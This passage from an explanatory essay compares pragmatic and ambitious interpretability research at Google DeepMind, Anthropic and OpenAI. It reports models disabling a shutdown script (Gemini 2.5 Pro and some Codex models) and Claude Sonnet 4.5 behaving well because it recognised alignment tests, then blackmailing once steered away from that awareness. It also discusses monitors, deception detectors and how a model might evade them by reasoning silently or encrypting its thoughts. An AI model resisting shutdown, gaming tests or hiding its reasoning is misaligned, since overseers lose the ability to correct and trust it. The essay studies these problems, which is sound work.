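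So at least some of the noise came from the instrument. This doesn't mean the early layers are part of a workspace, because nobody has shown that "Japan" at layer 2 is available for the range of uses that Gurnee and colleagues tested in later layers.

Anthropic described another version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Some positions in the texts give very noisy derivatives, which spoil an average that counts every position equally. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns a weight for each cluster, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out meaningless tokens. In results Anthropic presents as preliminary, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

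### Using the lens to decide where to probe

The J-lens may also help researchers choose which positions and layers to probe, an old problem in probing. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026), Dimofte, Bau and colleagues studied two open models that steer an agent through small mazes and reason in writing before each move. They listed several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations. They defined the "loudness" of direction at a position as the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens assigns to those tokens.

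The researchers then used probes to predict which of four moves the model would make if its reasoning stopped at a given position. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions was right 75.1 percent of the time at the loudest positions and 65.5 percent at random ones, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The advantage persisted after the researchers excluded direction words and their neighbours, so the lens was finding more than the places where the model had written "left". Loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict how well the probes read direction. Using the method to choose a layer was not clearly better than taking the middle one.

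The J-lens could not replace the probe for predicting the agent's next move. Dimofte and colleagues tested this by taking whichever of the four action words the lens ranked highest as its prediction. These predictions were right 26.6 percent of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2 percent in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The lens could locate activations that carried information about the next move, but it usually failed to predict the move itself. Dimofte and colleagues did not intervene on those activations, so it is still unknown whether the agent's moves depend on them.

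## What two laboratories decided to do first, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who can read something from an activation must decide whether to use the reading at once or first find out what the activation does in the network. For several years, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly tried to find out first. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described Anthropic's work as laying a foundation, which meant dealing with superposition before pursuing larger aims. Google DeepMind's team began using readings first in 2025, and Anthropic's did the same during 2026. Both teams have published their reasons, and other researchers have objected.

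### Google DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

In September 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The team had been aiming for near-complete reverse engineering, but the results, including its own, had disappointed it. Sparse autoencoders still left part of each activation unexplained, with no sign that the gap would close. Ablation results were hard to interpret because of self-repair, in which other components often compensate for the one researchers disable. The behaviour that worries people now also tends to come from large models that reason at length, use tools and sample their words partly at random, whereas most circuit methods explain a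 single pass through the network. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the legible part, and the team is willing to leave the tail unexplained.

Under the new approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and turn it into a proxy task, a measurable version they can attempt on a current model. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. Success should show up in the model's behaviour. The team would give little weight to a finding that some dictionary feature has causal effects and seems to represent awareness of being tested, and more to a finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail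 more often.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. For example, a deception probe can score well on a test by detecting talk of lying rather than actual deception. But the team thinks it would have seen the limits of sparse autoencoders much sooner if it had tested them on practical tasks in early 2024 instead of trying to improve their reconstructions.

The team's other rule is to try the simplest method first, even one that ignores the network's internals. It had followed this rule when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, and its instructions warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found it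 trying to satisfy two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, although its behavior looked like self-preservation. After they added a sentence giving shutdown absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

The programme leaves room for deeper understanding, provided that a hypothesis leads to a prediction that could fail. One project that the team supervised compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, with the base model it was built from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. The base model could also backtrack quite well if someone supplied the "Wait", so the researchers guessed that reasoning training largely teaches a model when to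 backtrack. To test this, they had the base model do the writing and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it towards backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This supports the guess about what training added, which the test could easily have contradicted, but it doesn't explain how either model backtracks.

Researchers may also follow their curiosity, but the team recommends stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would test whether their discovery is real.

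### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The main example in the announcement comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time on Anthropic's alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

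Nanda describes the remedy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement. The researchers recorded activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on another saying that the model was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations during the alignment tests, and the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Nanda says that the field's reverse engineering work contributed nothing useful to this result. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

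This involved very little reading of the model's internal representations. The researchers knew that v separated two prompts they had written, but not how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, which later components respond to v, or whether the model distinguishes "this is a test" from "this is fiction". The suppression was also only partial. Several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, yet did not lead to blackmail. Those vectors may have stopped the model from writing about its suspicion without removing it, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have changed something besides suspicion.

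In a footnote, Google DeepMind raises a version of this second possibility, that Sonnet 4.5 might never have misbehaved on its own and the vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. An invented example shows why the 8 percent cannot rule this out. Suppose an activation has two numbers, s for how much a situation looks like a test and c for how strongly the model objects to causing harm. The test prompt gives (1, 0.4), because talk of tests also activates ethical concepts, and the real-user prompt gives (0, 0). The vector v is the difference between them, (1, 0.4). In the blackmail scenario the activation is (1, 1), and subtracting v leaves (0, 0.6), which removes the sense of being tested but also weakens the objection to causing harm.

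Suppose model A behaves well only while s is above 0.5, and model B only while c is above 0.7. Both start to blackmail after the subtraction, but B's good behaviour never depended on suspecting a test. Subtracting (1, 0) instead would tell them apart, because only A would then blackmail. In a real model, though, nobody knows which part of v corresponds to s and which to c.

Google DeepMind doesn't believe the confounder explains the result, and some later evidence supports that view. When researchers removed the Jacobian lens directions for test-related words from the same model, blackmail rose from none to about 7 percent of runs. That experiment also had weaknesses, but the researchers chose the directions in a completely different way, so it would be a coincidence if both interventions had accidentally weakened the model's objections to harm.

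Google DeepMind presents the case as proof that partial understanding is enough. That is mostly right. The auditors needed to know only that the 0 percent result was untrustworthy, which did not require knowing how Sonnet 4.5 detects a test. But they still needed some knowledge of what the representations do, because if the confounder were real, the 0 percent result would have been accurate and the intervention would have caused the problem. Either way, the 8 percent result is a poor estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use, since Google DeepMind considers the tests highly contrived.

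According to Google DeepMind, the study began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, so it too started without a proxy task. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and in this study a target could have misled the researchers. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they would have found one that causes blackmail, whether or not it was related to tests.

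### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year after Google DeepMind's announcement. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, often at a higher level than individual components.

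One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The shutdown investigation was quick because Gemini's written reasoning contained the explanation. The same method would fail on a model that reached its decision without writing out its reasoning, in which case researchers following Google DeepMind's rule would move on to harder methods. In a companion post, Google DeepMind had already warned that a change in training could make written reasoning uninformative, and that future models might reason in vectors instead of words. It suggested that interpretability researchers might then translate the vectors back into language.

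Another reason is that AI systems have caused real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation led it to act that way. These questions are about single events, and Google DeepMind had identified the same kind of work in its companion post. It describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, the developer needs to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the two call for very different responses.

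Lindsey says that fully explaining mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on text readouts in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

That caution fits the invented details that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in their natural language autoencoders' explanations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post criticising the new approach, objects that nobody can trace an explanation back to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the network writing the explanation may hallucinate the thinking it is supposed to monitor. The objection is most serious when a model has reasoned silently, which is when Anthropic most wants the tool, because there is no text to check the explanation against.

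### The case for understanding mechanisms first

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. The post defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It gives Gao's personal opinion, not the OpenAI team's.

The first concerns hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from outside, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares current practice to fixing a program by adding lines that print a few values. Each run gives the programmer a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer had not noticed making. On this view, the Sonnet 4.5 study was like printing one value. It could not show whether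 the model resembled A or B in the invented example, but seeing how later layers used the vector would.

The second reason is that future systems will probably differ from present ones. Someone who knows why a software fix works can judge which changes would break it, or at least get some warning, while someone who found the fix by switching settings until the software worked cannot. Gao adds that researchers already expect many pragmatic methods to break at some point and hope they last long enough. Preparing for future systems was also part of the field's original purpose. testingthewaters quotes a founding paper from 2021 in which Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering might help to anticipate the safety problems of models "that have not yet been built".

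Gao rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback, since researchers can measure their progress. One measure replaces activations with values simulated from their written explanations, much as Goodfire later did with single neurons. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these measures, so researchers use weaker versions and try to progress to stricter ones.

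Gao points to smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao says the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models the team trained from scratch to have few connections, but guesses that the method will extend to existing models. The longer-term plan is to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

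A commenter on Gao's post adds that developers who keep changing a model until a detector stops flagging it may end up with a model whose bad behaviour the detector misses. Understanding the cause of the behaviour would let them correct it at its source, and this approach might also be harder for a model to evade. Another commenter imagines an AI that encrypts its thoughts so that monitors find nothing.

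Others object to how researchers would choose projects under the pragmatic programme. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, let alone uses within ten years, and fears that planning for impact steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the approach forces researchers to choose between understanding and results. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers judge it against less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything.

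### Replies from the pragmatic side

The most direct reply to Gao comes from a commenter who asks what "full understanding" would be. The commenter argues that no one person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. A person could instead answer one question at a time by looking up the relevant parts, but to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which requires considering all the detail again. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is good enough, the commenter doesn't see why the work should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter does like most of the ambitious projects and agrees that their results are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

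Google DeepMind likewise calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not want it to stop. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Another commenter responds to the point about Newton and Darwin that most progress comes from small steps, and that people who think small steps can greatly reduce the risk are right to take them.

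The two sides also interpret the field's record differently. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, lists practical gains from interpretability, such as a better image classifier in 2013 and improved designs for language models. These examples are good evidence that the research has been useful, but they help less in this dispute because they are improvements in performance, and several came from understanding only one part of a network.

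### Showing that something is absent

The ambitious side's best argument may be about safety guarantees. A developer would like to know that a model is not deceptive, but finding no deception is only weak evidence that there is none. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but also as saying that "failure to do so tells us little".

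A calculation with invented numbers shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is deceptive, and a detector catches half of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive is

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85 percent

If the detector stays silent, the chance is

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 5 percent

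An alarm greatly raises the probability that a model is deceptive, but the absence of one only halves it. To bring that probability down to 0.1 percent when no alarm sounds, the detector would have to catch about 99 percent of deceptive models. Nobody can measure what share of strategic deception a detector catches, because researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

A developer could avoid this problem only with a complete account of the mechanism, which would let them check every computation that might produce deception. If a circuit explains 80 percent of a behaviour, something rare could hide in the other 20 percent, and a backdoor that activates on one phrase would need far less than that. Accounts can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So the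 ambitious side is right that only knowledge of mechanism could prove a model safe, but that would take a more complete account than anyone has produced for a large language model. Google DeepMind avoids the difficulty by choosing goals that don't need such a proof. That is sensible for investigating an incident, but a developer still needs to know whether a powerful model is safe before releasing it.

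### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of the dispute would disappear if the two sides knew more, for example about how long it will take AI to match people at most intellectual work. Google DeepMind wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It puts extra weight on the possibility that such AI arrives in two to five years, because work done now would matter most in that case. A supporter of the ambitious approach thinks that there may be more than a few years and that AI systems could do much of the work. But Google DeepMind says it would prefer quick feedback even if it expected to wait twenty years, so a longer timeline would not fully resolve the disagreement.

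They also disagree about how much future systems will resemble present ones. Google DeepMind expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models if they arrive soon. Gao expects large differences. If Gao is right, the vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 may be useless on its successors, but a circuit from a small model trained to have few connections may be useless on them too.

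Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the leading ones. Cammarata is much more hopeful that reverse engineering is feasible. He thinks most neurons are already readable, though that claim is still disputed.

Google DeepMind and Gao disagree about what counts as understanding, and more facts would not settle the disagreement. Google DeepMind holds that researchers understand a behaviour well enough when they can use their explanation to predict what will change it, and it wants to judge even reverse engineering by results on tasks. Gao wants an explanation that can replace the computation itself, so that the model still works when researchers substitute the explanation for the real activations or remove everything outside the circuit. When the Google DeepMind team clarified Gemini's instructions, the model stopped resisting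 shutdown. By the team's standard, this was enough to explain the resistance, but by Gao's the team had only found instructions that worked.

A later result gives some support to each side. Palisade, another research group, tried the same clarified instructions on other models and found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown. Another simple test had shown where the explanation stopped applying, as supporters of the pragmatic approach hope, but there was no sign of this limit in the explanation itself. Google DeepMind speculates that models trained for coding may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but it cannot check this by examining their activations because the models are closed.
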